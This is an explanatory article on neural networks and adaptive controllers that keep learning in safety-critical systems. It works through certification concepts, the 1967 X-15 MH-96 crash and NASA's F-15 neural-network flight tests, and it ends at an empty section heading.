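# Neural networks that keep learning in safety-critical systems, and how autonomy affects the severity of malfunctions

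## How safety-critical systems are approved, and what learning in operation changes

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set by training the network on examples. In most products, training ends before the network goes into service. With online learning, the network keeps adjusting its weights from new data while in service, for example while controlling an aircraft or an engine. This can help a controller cope with damage or wear that nobody foresaw. But the system in service gradually becomes different from the one an authority examined, and that examination matters because these machines can kill people.

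### Severity, probability and risk at a crossroads

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines a safety-critical system as one whose failures or malfunctions can harm its users, the public or the environment. Reactor controls, ventilators and traffic lights all qualify.

A malfunction is any behaviour that departs from the intended function, whatever the cause. If the lights at a crossroads show green in both directions at once, the cause could be a burnt-out part, a programmer's mistake or, in a system that learns, something wrongly learned. Severity is how bad the harm is if the malfunction leads to an accident. In this case, cars would hit each other side-on at speed, and deaths are quite possible. Lights stuck on red in every direction are also a malfunction, but they usually cause only a queue. Severity is separate from the probability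 of harm, since two greens will probably hurt someone at rush hour but probably no one on an empty road at four in the morning.

Risk combines severity and probability. The National Academies contrast a reactor meltdown, which is rare and catastrophic, with a car crash, which is more frequent and less severe. No system has zero risk, so engineers call a system safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates for that use. At the crossroads, they could bring the risk below that level by making a collision less likely, say with a separate circuit that switches every light to flashing amber when it detects two greens, or less severe, with a lower speed limit.

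An assurance level is a grade that sets how much evidence a function needs before anyone may rely on it. Industry uses Safety Integrity Levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4. According to the National Academies, traffic lights could need only SIL 1, while fly-by-wire flight controls, in which computers and wiring carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, would need SIL 4. Cars have their own scale (ASIL A to D), and aviation has Design Assurance Levels (from DAL E up to DAL A). *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*, a 2023 survey by Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, compares the three scales and gives a dangerous failure rate for the most critical systems of about one in a billion hours of operation, or one in some 114,000 years. Nobody can run a test that long, so the higher grades also require evidence about how engineers designed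 and checked the system.

Certification is an authority's formal finding, based on evidence, that a system meets its safety requirements. According to a 2015 study for NASA by two companies, Rockwell Collins and SIFT, certification in civil aviation is based on the idea that engineers completely specify how a system should behave, and verify that it does, before it operates.

### What a weight is, and how one update moves it

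*Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study by Honeywell and NASA engineers for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes a neural network as layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through another function, usually a curved one. The outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next.

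In each training step, the training program gives the network an example with a known right answer and measures how far off the network's output is. It then works backwards through the layers to find which direction of change in each weight would shrink the error, and moves each weight a little in that direction. Training repeats this step many times. The same arithmetic can also change the weights while the system is in operation. Wilkinson and colleagues use "training" for learning that happens beforehand, in a controlled setting, and "learning" for the wider category that includes both.

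A network with two weights is enough to show why the setting matters. The numbers that follow are invented. Imagine that the network controls the pause at the crossroads, the few seconds when every light is red so that the last cars can clear the junction. Its output y, in seconds, is

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where x₁ is the speed of approaching traffic in tens of metres per second, and x₂ is 1 on a wet road and 0 on a dry one. (The curved function is left out to keep the sums short.) Both weights start at 1.

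Before installation, engineers test the wet case at 20 metres per second. The inputs are 2 and 1, so the pause is 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3 seconds. The specification requires at least 2.8 seconds, so the network passes.

The lights then go into service with learning switched on. On a dry afternoon, with traffic again at 20 metres per second, the inputs are 2 and 0 and the network gives a pause of 2 seconds. A sensor reports that the junction was clear after 1 second, so the learning rule takes 1 as the target t. A common form of the rule is

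new wᵢ = old wᵢ + η(t − y)xᵢ

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Take η = 0.1. The error t − y is 1 − 2 = −1, so:

- w₁ becomes 1 + 0.1 × (−1) × 2 = 0.8
- w₂ becomes 1 + 0.1 × (−1) × 0 = 1, which is no change

The update has shortened the dry-road pause to 1.6 seconds, closer to what the sensor reported, as intended. But the wet-road pause is now 0.8 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2.6 seconds, which fails the specification. It changed because it also depends on w₁, even though no part broke and no wet-road data came in after the test. If the same dry reading keeps arriving, w₁ settles at 0.5 and the wet-road pause at 2 seconds.

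Not every update does damage. A different reading might have left the answer for wet conditions unchanged or lengthened the pause. But nobody can tell what an update has done without checking again, and in a real network, with thousands or billions of weights, one update can change the answers to a great many inputs at once. The result also depends on where the system has operated, so identical lights at a rainier junction would end up with different weights. For this reason, Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues call a system that adapts in service "one of a kind". According to Wilkinson and colleagues, engineers can predict such a system's performance only if they know its learning history.

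### Frozen, updated, adaptive and online-learning systems

People use "AI that learns" for several things that an authority has to treat quite differently.

A frozen network has weights that developers fix before deployment. Wilkinson and colleagues describe one that Goodrich and Barron Associates built to measure fuel in flight. Fuel tanks have awkward shapes and their sensors respond unevenly, so the usual gauge looks up the fuel level in a very large table that engineers generate from a detailed simulation. The two companies trained a network on data from the same simulation, checked it against separate data, and then fixed the weights. The network needed far less computing capacity than the table. It also raised much the same concerns in operation as ordinary software would, provided that someone had thoroughly reviewed its nonlinear behaviour. That conclusion does not apply to every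 frozen network. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which reports on research from 2021 to 2024, still finds that certification methods for AI in aircraft need significant advances.

A frozen network can still be updated often. The manufacturer collects data from service, trains a new version offline, tests it and installs it. In the crossroads example, engineers would rerun the wet test on the new weights, get 2.6 seconds and reject the version. The weights might change every month, but never without that check, so the time it takes limits how often updates can come.

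A conventional adaptive controller adjusts its own parameters in operation and need not contain a neural network. It may have a single adjustable gain, the number that sets how strongly it reacts to an error, which it raises or lowers after measuring how the aircraft responds. Many autopilots also change their gains in flight, but they pick them from a table according to airspeed. Wilkinson and colleagues do not count these as adaptive because engineers worked out every entry in advance. *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems* (Rushby, 2009) uses a looser definition, systems that can change their behaviour at runtime, which does not distinguish between the two kinds of controller.

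In a network that learns online, the weights change during operation. If the network controls something, it is an adaptive controller, but it has far more changing parameters than a conventional one, and they are much harder to interpret. An engineer can plot one gain against airspeed and see whether it looks sensible, but cannot check thousands of weights this way. An accident involving an adaptive controller without a neural network is therefore evidence about self-adjustment in operation, but not much evidence about neural networks in particular.

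The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, uses "learned AI" for systems that stay fixed in operation and "learning AI" for those that keep changing. It avoids the terms "off-line" and "on-line" learning because readers might take "on-line" to mean learning while connected to the Internet. That concern is reasonable, since a frozen network can receive approved updates over the Internet and a controller can learn online in an aircraft with no data link. The FAA's distinction is based on whether the designer directly controls the algorithm or the algorithm adapts in the field. If it adapts in the field, the authority cannot qualify each version separately and has to consider the learning process itself.

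### Why anyone wants learning in operation

Damage is the most dramatic reason to let a controller keep learning in operation. An aircraft that loses part of a control surface no longer responds as its designers assumed, and a controller with fixed settings keeps sending commands suited to the intact aircraft. A controller that measures how the aircraft actually responds could find settings that work for the damaged aircraft.

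Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues describe Kurd and Kelly's design for a gas turbine aircraft engine controller, which combines a neural network with fuzzy logic (rules that allow degrees of truth) and adapts as the engine gradually wears. Without adaptation, designers have to pick settings that are tolerable for both a new engine and an old one, and probably ideal for neither. More generally, Wilkinson and colleagues note that a fixed controller gives up some performance to stay robust over a range of conditions, and that an adaptive one can partly avoid this trade-off.

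A system may also receive inputs that its training data doesn't cover. The National Academies warn that a learned model is untrustworthy on such inputs, and that current methods struggle even to recognise them. *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools for the Certification*, a paper on aircraft and spacecraft controllers that learn, lists "unknown, changing, or poorly defined operating environments" among the reasons for building such controllers.

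Some of these motives require online learning more than others. If an engine wears over months or a road network changes slowly, the manufacturer could often retrain the system on the ground and ship a tested version. A damaged aircraft may have only seconds or minutes, which is too little time for a tested update. Adaptation also doesn't always help. Wilkinson and colleagues think it may bring no benefit where engineers already know the machine's behaviour well across its whole range, and a controller that adapts too slowly may be less robust than a fixed one. An adaptive controller can also respond to sensor noise as if the machine had changed.

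### Autonomy and control authority

Autonomy is the degree to which a system decides and acts without a human approving or correcting each action. Some standards define it more narrowly. The international standard ISO 22989, as Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues quote it, counts a system as autonomous only if it can modify "its operating domain or its goals" without outside intervention or oversight. Treating autonomy as a matter of degree is more useful for comparing real machines, because few would meet the ISO definition.

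Control authority is how far and how fast a system can move the thing it controls, and it can vary independently of autonomy. For example, a damper that steadies an aircraft's nose many times a second without a pilot approving the corrections acts autonomously, but it has little authority if it can move the rudder by only a few degrees.

A system's autonomy does not depend on whether it learns. Ordinary traffic lights do not learn, but they are autonomous to some degree because no officer approves each change of signal. A frozen network could also drive a car with nobody at the wheel. The FAA describes maintenance software that compares a real component with a computer model of it and flags the need for preventive work. The agency suggests that the comparison could be more thorough if the software learned over time. The software would still only advise, and a mechanic would decide what to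 do.

Two claims about these systems need examining. The first is that a network that keeps learning in operation is harder to certify than a frozen one, because its behaviour can change after the authority has examined it. The roboticist Alan Winfield goes further in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 1* (2017), writing that learning invalidates any certification. The second claim is that the more a system acts without a human, the worse the consequences of its malfunctions tend to be. This claim concerns only severity, not how often malfunctions happen.

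## The X-15 crash of 1967 and its self-adjusting flight controller

On 15 November 1967 an X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, broke up in a dive, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams of the US Air Force. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls this the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. The aircraft's flight controller, the Honeywell MH-96, was adaptive but contained no neural network. It adjusted only three numbers, the gains for pitch (nose up or down), roll, and yaw (nose left or right), so engineers can follow how the adjustment went wrong.

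### Why engineers wanted a self-adjusting gain

A B-52 bomber dropped the X-15 at about 45,000 feet (14 km). Its rocket engine could then take it to six times the speed of sound and above 350,000 feet (107 km), and the pilot glided it to a landing. The free flight lasted about 12 minutes on average.

The X-15 steered with tail surfaces that deflect the passing air. Near the top of the flight, where there was almost no air, small rockets called reaction controls turned the aircraft instead. On the way down, the tail surfaces regained their effect very quickly.

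The controller's gain was the number of degrees it moved a control surface for each degree per second of unwanted rotation. At a gain of 0.5, if the nose is swinging 4 degrees per second too fast, the controller moves the surface by 2 degrees. In thin air that has little effect, so the gain needs to be high. In thick air the same 2 degrees can push the nose back past where it should be. The controller then corrects the other way and overshoots again, and the oscillation can grow.

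Unlike a fixed table of gains, the MH-96 needed neither reliable air measurements nor good advance knowledge of the aerodynamics, according to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971). In a simulator, engineers changed the X-15's aerodynamic properties until nobody could fly it unaided, and it still handled acceptably with the MH-96. Technicians also replaced part of the real aircraft's tail with a distorted panel from another X-15, with no effect on handling.

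The other two X-15s had conventional controllers. Pilots rated these about as highly as the MH-96 for most of a flight, but the MH-96 was clearly better outside the atmosphere and during re-entry. It damped the aircraft's swings before the air became thick. With the conventional controllers, the swings often continued into the part of the descent where a badly timed correction could make them worse.

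### How the MH-96 set its gain

When the pilot moved the stick, an electronic model calculated how fast the aircraft should rotate in response. The controller subtracted the rotation rate its gyroscopes measured, multiplied the difference by the gain, and moved the tail surfaces accordingly.

To find the right gain, the MH-96 kept raising it until the system was on the verge of instability. At that point, which NASA calls the critical gain, a small, steady oscillation appears, known as a limit cycle. A circuit called the gain changer measured the oscillation and lowered the gain if it exceeded a preset size. When the oscillation died away, the gain rose again. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, a 2008 conference paper, write the gain changer's input as

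y = |filtered controller output| − k

where the filter passes only the frequencies at which instability is likely to show, and k is the largest acceptable oscillation. If y is positive the gain goes down, and if y is negative it goes up.

The gain changer used only the oscillation to infer whether the gain was too high. It did not measure airspeed or altitude. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system becomes unstable when the gain times the effectiveness of the tail surfaces exceeds 10. At an effectiveness of 20, the critical gain is 0.5. If the aircraft descends and the effectiveness doubles to 40, the critical gain falls to 0.25. Normally the surfaces start to shake slightly and the gain changer lowers the gain. If it doesn't detect the shaking, the gain stays at 0.5, which is now twice the critical value.

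NASA found that the controller could set the gain too low or too high. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements could resemble the oscillation it monitored and lower the gain unnecessarily. Slack in the mechanical linkages absorbed small oscillations, so the gain drifted too high.

Saturation was more dangerous. A part is saturated when it has reached a limit and cannot follow a larger command. The X-15's tail surfaces could move at most 26 degrees per second. Swinging a surface 15 degrees each way once every two seconds would require a peak speed of 2π × 0.5 × 15, or about 47 degrees per second. The surface would fall behind the command, and a late correction can make an oscillation grow.

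The electronics had limits as well. A large command could hold a signal at its limit, which erased the small, fast oscillation that the gain changer needed to detect. The gain changer then raised the gain past its critical value. The aircraft itself began to oscillate, more and more violently, until its control surfaces were moving at their maximum speed. According to NASA, the oscillation then sustained itself.

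*Operational Experiences and Characteristics of the X-15 Flight Control System* (Tremant, 1962) reports that limit cycles also occurred with the X-15's conventional, non-adaptive controller, at high gain in dense air. The pilot selected the gain on that controller, whereas in the MH-96 the circuit that was supposed to lower an excessive gain could be the one that had raised it.

### What happened on flight 3-65

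According to *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* by Barshi, Statler and Orr, the B-52 released Adams at 10:30:07. One minute later, at about 90,000 feet (27 km), electricity began to arc from the motor of an experimental probe in the right wingtip. Nobody had operated this probe on a high-altitude flight before, and management had not required a test under those conditions. The arcing disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes.

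Warning lights for the flight-data computer and the instruments came on. Adams rocked the wings for a planned experiment but banked further than intended, and the nose began to drift slowly to the right. He then reported that the pitch and roll dampers, which steady the aircraft, had disengaged. By the peak of the flight, at 266,000 feet (81 km), the aircraft was pointing about 15 degrees away from its direction of travel. The drift soon resumed and continued until the aircraft was descending sideways.

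At 10:33:39 Adams said that the aircraft seemed "squirrelly", and 22 seconds later he said that he was in a spin. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) puts the loss of control at 230,000 feet (70 km) and nearly five times the speed of sound. The X-15 turned three times and came out of the spin at 10:34:30, upside down in a 45-degree dive. NASA's *X-15 Ship #3 Launched over Delamar Lake, NV* credits the recovery to some combination of Adams's technique and the aircraft's natural stability.

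Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, a sustained oscillation. The tail surfaces swung to the ends of their travel and back at 26 degrees per second. Meanwhile, the air was growing denser, so the gain needed to come down. The same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so saturation in one axis could leave no control for the other. At 10:34:54, 17 seconds after the oscillation began, the aircraft started to break up.

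The accounts differ slightly on what broke the aircraft. According to the 1971 NASA report, the saturated controller could no longer damp the motions left over from the spin, which continued until the forces exceeded the strength of the structure. Barshi and colleagues attribute the forces directly to the oscillation of the control surfaces. In both accounts, the MH-96 contributed to the breakup after the spin had ended.

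### The controller, the pilot and the ground

Much had gone wrong before the spin, and only some of it involved the MH-96. The controller switched the reaction controls on and off according to its gain. Electrical noise could lower the gain, and Barshi and colleagues say the reaction controls worked only intermittently during the wing-rocking manoeuvre. The gain was therefore probably too low on the way up and too high on the way down.

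Shortly after the peak, Adams switched to operating the reaction controls directly. The main attitude instrument was in a precision mode that pilots used only occasionally, but the evidence suggests that Adams responded as if it were in its normal mode. He did not correct the yaw error. He was also supposed to turn off the MH-96 when he took direct control, and apparently forgot. Barshi and colleagues think that turning it off would probably have prevented the limit cycle. It is harder to know whether he could then have pulled out of an inverted dive at more than four times the speed of sound.

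Adams's workload was extremely high, and some of his flight data came from a computer whose malfunction light was on. The people on the ground had more time to think. They could see that the telemetry was erratic, and one of them noticed that its altitude and speed readings disagreed with the radar. Another reported that Adams seemed to have a control problem. Yet the flight controller on the ground kept telling Adams that he was in good shape. Two seconds after Adams reported the spin, the controller asked him to retract an experiment and turn on a camera. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it when the malfunctions became clear.

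The original accident board also raised the possibility that Adams had vertigo. It recommended medical screening for future X-15 pilots and a heading display for the control room, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft, Sometimes the Rocket*. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected Adams during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres. The electrical failure and the confusing display seem enough to explain much of what he did. The final oscillation is the part of the accident most clearly attributable to the adaptive controller.

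### A later adaptive law in a simulated X-15

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky examined how the MH-96 and the aircraft's dynamics might together have led to the crash, and what a more modern adaptive controller would have done. Their 2008 paper describes an earlier version of the work in detail. They built a simulated X-15 that could move and rotate in every direction, and reconstructed the MH-96 from published descriptions. With no failure, the simulated aircraft's altitude stayed close to the plan, with an error of at most about 1% of the maximum altitude.

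The simulation then represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface, starting 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated heading drifted to around 15 degrees, and the aircraft left its planned path near the peak and fell into a spinning dive while the adaptive gain oscillated in a limit cycle. With the same failure, the newer controller completed the flight almost as well as it would have without the failure.

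One reason is how it treats saturation. A simple adaptive law takes the whole error e, the gap between how the aircraft moves and how it ought to move, as a sign that its parameters need changing. But if a surface has reached its limit, no change of parameters can close the part of the gap that the limit causes. The newer law calculates that part, e_Δ, and adapts only to the rest:

e_u = e − e_Δ

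If the nose is rotating 5 degrees per second too slowly and the limit accounts for 4 of those degrees per second, the law adapts to an error of 1 degree per second rather than 5. The law also bounds the size of its parameters and has a proof of stability under stated assumptions.

Dydek and colleagues claimed in 2008 that every X-15 flight would have been safe with such a controller, but their simulation cannot establish that. It represented the electrical fault as a weakened tail surface, which is a guess, and the real fault also affected the computer and the instruments. An ordinary automatic controller stood in for Adams, so the simulation left out pilot errors such as misreading a display or forgetting a switch. Dydek and colleagues had no flight recordings and worked from the radio transcript. Their simulated aircraft did not rock its wings excessively and never recovered from the spin,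 so its limit cycle arose differently from the one that followed Adams's recovery.

Another difference is that the simulation limited how far the control surfaces could move, to 30 degrees each way, whereas the oscillation in 1967 ran into a limit on how fast they could move. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (Gaudio, Annaswamy and colleagues, 2019) later presented an adaptive law that accounts for both. Besides handling saturation differently, the newer controller in the simulation measured more of the aircraft's motion than the MH-96, and it added its adaptive part to a conventional controller that the researchers had tuned for ten points along the flight path. The simulation is good evidence that a better design could survive one severe failure, but not that the adaptive law alone was responsible.

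### Why 64 earlier flights were not enough

The MH-96 had flown on 64 X-15 flights before Adams's last one, and it had met all its performance specifications in acceptance tests. Engineers had earlier tried adaptive control on F-94 and F-101 jets, but those aircraft could not reach most of the X-15's speeds and altitudes, and the F-101's control system had much less slack than the X-15's. Several faults therefore appeared only when engineers connected the MH-96 to a full-size X-15 simulator. They fixed or reduced these faults.

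Earlier flights had already revealed the saturation problem. NASA describes two flights on which the X-15 briefly became uncontrollable in roll because pitch was using all the available control. In one of them, a "rather modest" pitch command and some roll were enough to trigger this, because the pitch gain was already far above its critical value. But the earlier flights had not shown how the problem would affect the aircraft in a steep dive into thickening air, just after a spin.

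The rule for setting the gain depended on detecting the oscillation. This usually worked while the commands were moderate and the control surfaces could keep up. It could fail when the system reached its limits, which is most likely to happen when an aircraft is already in trouble. A long run of normal flights mostly shows how the system works within those limits, and more of them would have provided little evidence about how it works at the limits.

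The MH-96's backups had a similar gap. Its two gain computers were linked so that a broken circuit in one could not push the gain above its critical value, but two working computers can produce the same error if they receive the same saturated signal. Fixed-gain channels also ran alongside the adaptive ones in case those failed. They stopped the gain from falling too low, but in the dive it was too high.

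## NASA's F-15 and neural networks that learned in flight

In early 2006 NASA began test flights of a modified F-15 fighter in which three small neural networks changed their own weights while a pilot was flying. The networks had 23 weights in total, more than the three gains the X-15's controller had adjusted, but still few enough for engineers to trace a bad result to particular weights after the flight.

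NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project aimed to help pilots land damaged aircraft. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, the test team's account by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, notes that the pilots who have landed badly damaged aircraft were usually both very skilled and very lucky.

An earlier version of the system was designed to identify what had changed in the aircraft before correcting for it. According to Phelan, writing in *Flight International*, software measured the aircraft's characteristics in flight, and a network that could keep learning tracked how these differed from those in a network trained in advance. SpaceNews described the eventual aim as software that would compare the aircraft's operation with a database of normal operation and adjust the controls to make up for damage. The 2006 version adjusted the controls directly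 from errors in the aircraft's motion, so it did not need to identify which part had failed.

### From the stick to the control surfaces

When the pilot pulls the stick back, a model of the desired response, here called the reference model, converts the stick movement into the rate at which the nose should rise, as on the X-15. Flight equations normally start from the positions of the control surfaces and give the resulting acceleration. To produce the desired motion, the controller runs a simplified version of these equations backwards, from the desired acceleration to the surface positions. Engineers call this dynamic inversion.

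Because the equations are simplified, the aircraft never moves exactly as the reference model specifies. The difference is the tracking error. A conventional corrector with fixed gains responds to the error, to its accumulated total and to how fast it is changing. This copes with moderate mismatches, and the neural network is there for the larger ones that damage can cause. The controller combines the three parts as follows:

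commanded acceleration = reference acceleration + conventional correction − network output

Pitch, roll and yaw each have their own network, which simply adds up its weighted inputs. The pitch network has seven weights, the roll network six and the yaw network ten. Some inputs come from the other axes, so the pitch network can counteract pitching that a roll command causes. The full version of this type of network, called sigma-pi, also multiplies its inputs by one another. The engineers left out the multiplication to keep the number of weights small and the learning fast.

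Bosworth notes in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* that changing some of these weights is mathematically equivalent to changing the gains of the conventional corrector. The F-15 flights are therefore good evidence about controllers that adjust a couple of dozen numbers in flight, but weaker evidence about networks with millions of weights.

### The update law in numbers

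Eighty times a second, the system changed each weight by

ΔW = −G(ZB + L|Z|W)Δt

where

- W is the current weight and ΔW is the change to it
- B is the input that the weight multiplies
- Z is the learning signal, which combines the tracking error with its accumulated total
- G is the adaptation gain, or learning rate
- L sets the strength of a damping term that stops the weight from growing too far
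- Δt is the time step, 0.0125 seconds

Without the damping term, this is nearly the rule from the traffic-light example, which multiplies error, input and step size. It has a minus sign because the controller subtracts the network's output.

Take invented values of B = 1, G = 2 and L = 0.5, and a weight that starts at 0. The nose is rising too slowly, which gives a learning signal of 4. The first three updates are:

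- ΔW = −2 × (4 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 × 0) × 0.0125 = −0.1, so W = −0.1
- ΔW = −2 × (4 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 × (−0.1)) × 0.0125 = −0.095, so W = −0.195
- ΔW = −2 × (4 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 × (−0.195)) × 0.0125 ≈ −0.090, so W ≈ −0.285

The network's output is now −0.285. Subtracting it adds 0.285 to the commanded acceleration, which pushes the nose up harder. The damping term makes each step a little smaller than the last. If the error never went away, the weight would stop at −2, where the two terms in the brackets cancel.

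The example keeps Z at 4 to reflect the delay between the networks and the flight computer, which Burken, Hanson and colleagues report as four to five time steps in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*. With a five-step delay, the weight would reach about −0.45 before the first correction had any effect, so a network that learns quickly can easily overshoot.

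The engineers put a fixed limit on each weight and gave each learning input a dead zone, a range of small errors that the update law ignored. To set the dead zones, they flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator with an undamaged aircraft and added 20% to the errors they saw. The networks would then stay mostly inactive until something went wrong.

### What the stability proof guarantees

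Burken and colleagues cite a proof that neither the tracking error nor the weights can grow without limit. The proof uses a method named after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. Engineers choose one number, V, that measures how far the whole system is from where it should be, and show that V must fall whenever it gets too large.

Suppose damage changes the aircraft's acceleration by W\*B + d. W\* is the ideal weight, which would cancel as much of the change as the network can, and d is whatever no weight could cancel. If K is the strength of the conventional correction, the tracking error e changes at the rate

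−Ke + (W − W\*)B − d

Let the learning signal Z be simply e, and define

V = e²/2 + (W − W\*)²/(2G)

The first part grows with the error and the second with the distance between the weight and its ideal value. In the formula for how fast V changes, the term e(W − W\*)B appears once with a plus sign, from the error, and once with a minus sign, from the update law. The two cancel, which is why the update law has the form it does. This leaves

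rate of change of V = −Ke² − ed − L|e|W(W − W\*)

The first term always reduces V, and the last one does too when the weight is large. Only d and a small effect of the damping can increase V, and if d is bounded, V still falls once the error or the weight is big enough. With K = 2, L = 0.5, W\* = −1 and d never larger than 1, V can rise only while the error is below about 0.56 and the weight is between −2 and 1. If G is 2 and the system starts with no error and a weight of 0, the error can never exceed about 1.5.

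A damaged aircraft may not meet the conditions for this guarantee. The guarantee requires that d be bounded and that each command push the aircraft in the expected direction. If damage reversed the effect of a control, the two terms would add instead of cancelling, and learning would increase the error. The surfaces also have to deliver the acceleration the controller commands, which they cannot do once they saturate. The equations must also include everything important, such as any delay or flexing of the airframe. The F-15 had a delay of 0.05 to 0.06 seconds, and according to Bomben and colleagues, the engineers had to reduce the gain of an early version because it could have interacted badly with structural vibrations.

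Even when all the conditions hold, the result is fairly weak, because an error can stay bounded and still oscillate steadily or make the aircraft very unpleasant to fly. The argument above also treats the pilot's commands as given in advance, whereas a real pilot reacts to what the aircraft does.

### Limits, monitors and a way back

NASA did not rely on the proof to protect the crew. The ordinary flight control system had four redundant channels, but the learning software ran on a single computer with no backup. In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues describe the worst likely failure as a hardover, a command that quickly swings a control surface far over and holds it there. The pilots required that switching the system off never jolt the aircraft by more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways from its steady state.

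The first safeguard, a set of fixed limits on quantities such as acceleration, did not work well enough. When engineers inserted a nose-up hardover during development, the limit disconnected the networks at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft on to about 10.5 g. In a similar test in roll, the sideways acceleration never reached the limit, so the networks stayed connected.

The team then developed a floating limiter, which placed a window around the network's current command. The command could change at any speed inside the window, but the window itself could move only slowly. A gradual change, such as rebalancing an aircraft with a jammed surface, could therefore become quite large, while a sudden change could go only as far as the window's edge. If the command stayed at the edge for too long, or crossed a fixed outer limit, the networks disconnected. With this limiter, the same hardover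 peaked at about 2.3 g.

The flights stayed between 15,000 and 35,000 feet (4.6 to 10.7 km) and below the speed of sound. If the aircraft left the permitted range, the system switched back to conventional control laws, and the pilots had three ways to switch back themselves. The control room approved each switch selection before the crew made it. Engineers wanted an onboard monitor for the forces on the structure, but their model was too large for the flight computer. They monitored the forces from the ground instead and chose manoeuvres predicted to stay below 70% of the design limit. According to Bomben and colleagues, the forces on the ailerons reached 84% of the limit a few times.

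This is an early form of runtime assurance, in which a fixed monitor can override a learning controller. It worked in the F-15 partly because the damage was simulated, so disconnecting the system gave the pilot back a healthy aircraft. After real damage, disconnecting it would leave the conventional control laws to fly a damaged aircraft, which is the situation the networks are meant to improve.

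### Flights with altered canards

The test aircraft had two canards, small wings ahead of the main wings. They normally moved with the angle of attack, the angle at which the aircraft meets the air, and this kept the aircraft stable in pitch. To simulate damage, engineers multiplied this movement by a factor. With a factor of 1 the canards moved normally, and with a factor of −0.5 they moved half as far in the opposite direction.

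Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft, moved out of position, and corrected as quickly and precisely as they could. They also tracked a turning aircraft through a gun sight. They rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 for excellent to 10 for uncontrollable. Ratings of 1 to 3 are satisfactory, 4 to 6 indicate deficiencies that warrant improvement, and 7 to 9 indicate major deficiencies.

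With the multiplier at −0.5, the networks mostly helped. One pilot's rating for precise tracking in formation went from 2 to 3 with the failure and back to 2 with the networks on. The other's went from 1.5 to 4 and then to 2. But the second pilot thought the networks made large position changes slightly harder and sideways control worse in the gun-sight task.

Bosworth later analysed flights with stronger failures and found a clearer benefit from the networks. At a multiplier of −1.5 with the networks off, the aircraft would have become unstable if the effective gain of the pitch control had fallen by about another 18%. With the networks on, the gain could have fallen by about 44%, because the weights had raised it to compensate for the failure.

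To calculate those stability margins, Bosworth fixed the weights at their average values during the test manoeuvre, because the standard method assumes a system that does not change. This complicates certification, since the weights kept moving in flight, especially with the larger failures. When the pilot repeated a manoeuvre that swept the stick back and forth at increasing speed, one weight reached its limit and the gain went on rising. This brought the aircraft's response closer to the reference model but reduced the margin against rapid oscillations.

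The update law could not take this into account, because its only input was the tracking error. It would react to a loss of stability margin only after oscillations had started. Bosworth suggested feeding a measurement of the margin into the adaptation. As flown, the system could pass a stability check and then have a different margin after a few more manoeuvres.

### Flights with a jammed tail surface

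The F-15 has two stabilators, tail surfaces that pivot as a whole. They move together to control pitch and in opposite directions to help control roll. If one jams, a pitch command produces only half the usual turning force in pitch and also rolls the aircraft. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) reports measurements in which moving the stick forwards or backwards produced more roll than pitch.

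Computer simulations had looked promising. *Adaptive Control Using Neural Network Augmentation for a Modified F-15 Aircraft* (2006) reports that with a jammed stabilator, the networks reduced the unwanted vertical disturbance during a roll by about 40%. But those simulations used stick movements recorded in advance, so no pilot was reacting to the aircraft.

In flight, engineers froze the left stabilator at its normal trim position, or 2 or 4 degrees away from it. The pilots then flew the formation task. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes give these ratings for precise tracking:

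| Jam position | Pilot | Networks off | Networks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| At trim | A | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 |
| At trim | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees from trim | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2 degrees from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees from trim | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4 degrees from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

The ratings of 7 came from a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections get out of step with the aircraft's motion and each one adds to the next swing. Pilot B had not reported this oscillation in roll with the same failures and the networks off.

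The pilots had been learning as well. Pilot A disliked the first jam intensely, but on a later flight gave the same failure much better ratings. The recordings show that the pilots had begun to move the stick diagonally, apparently without noticing, which compensated for the unwanted roll. NASA's goal for the project was to improve the handling by one level of the Cooper-Harper scale. The networks achieved this when compared with Pilot A's first flight, but made no difference when compared with the later one. Bomben and colleagues recommend using guest pilots who have not already practised with smaller failures.

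### Why the oscillation appeared

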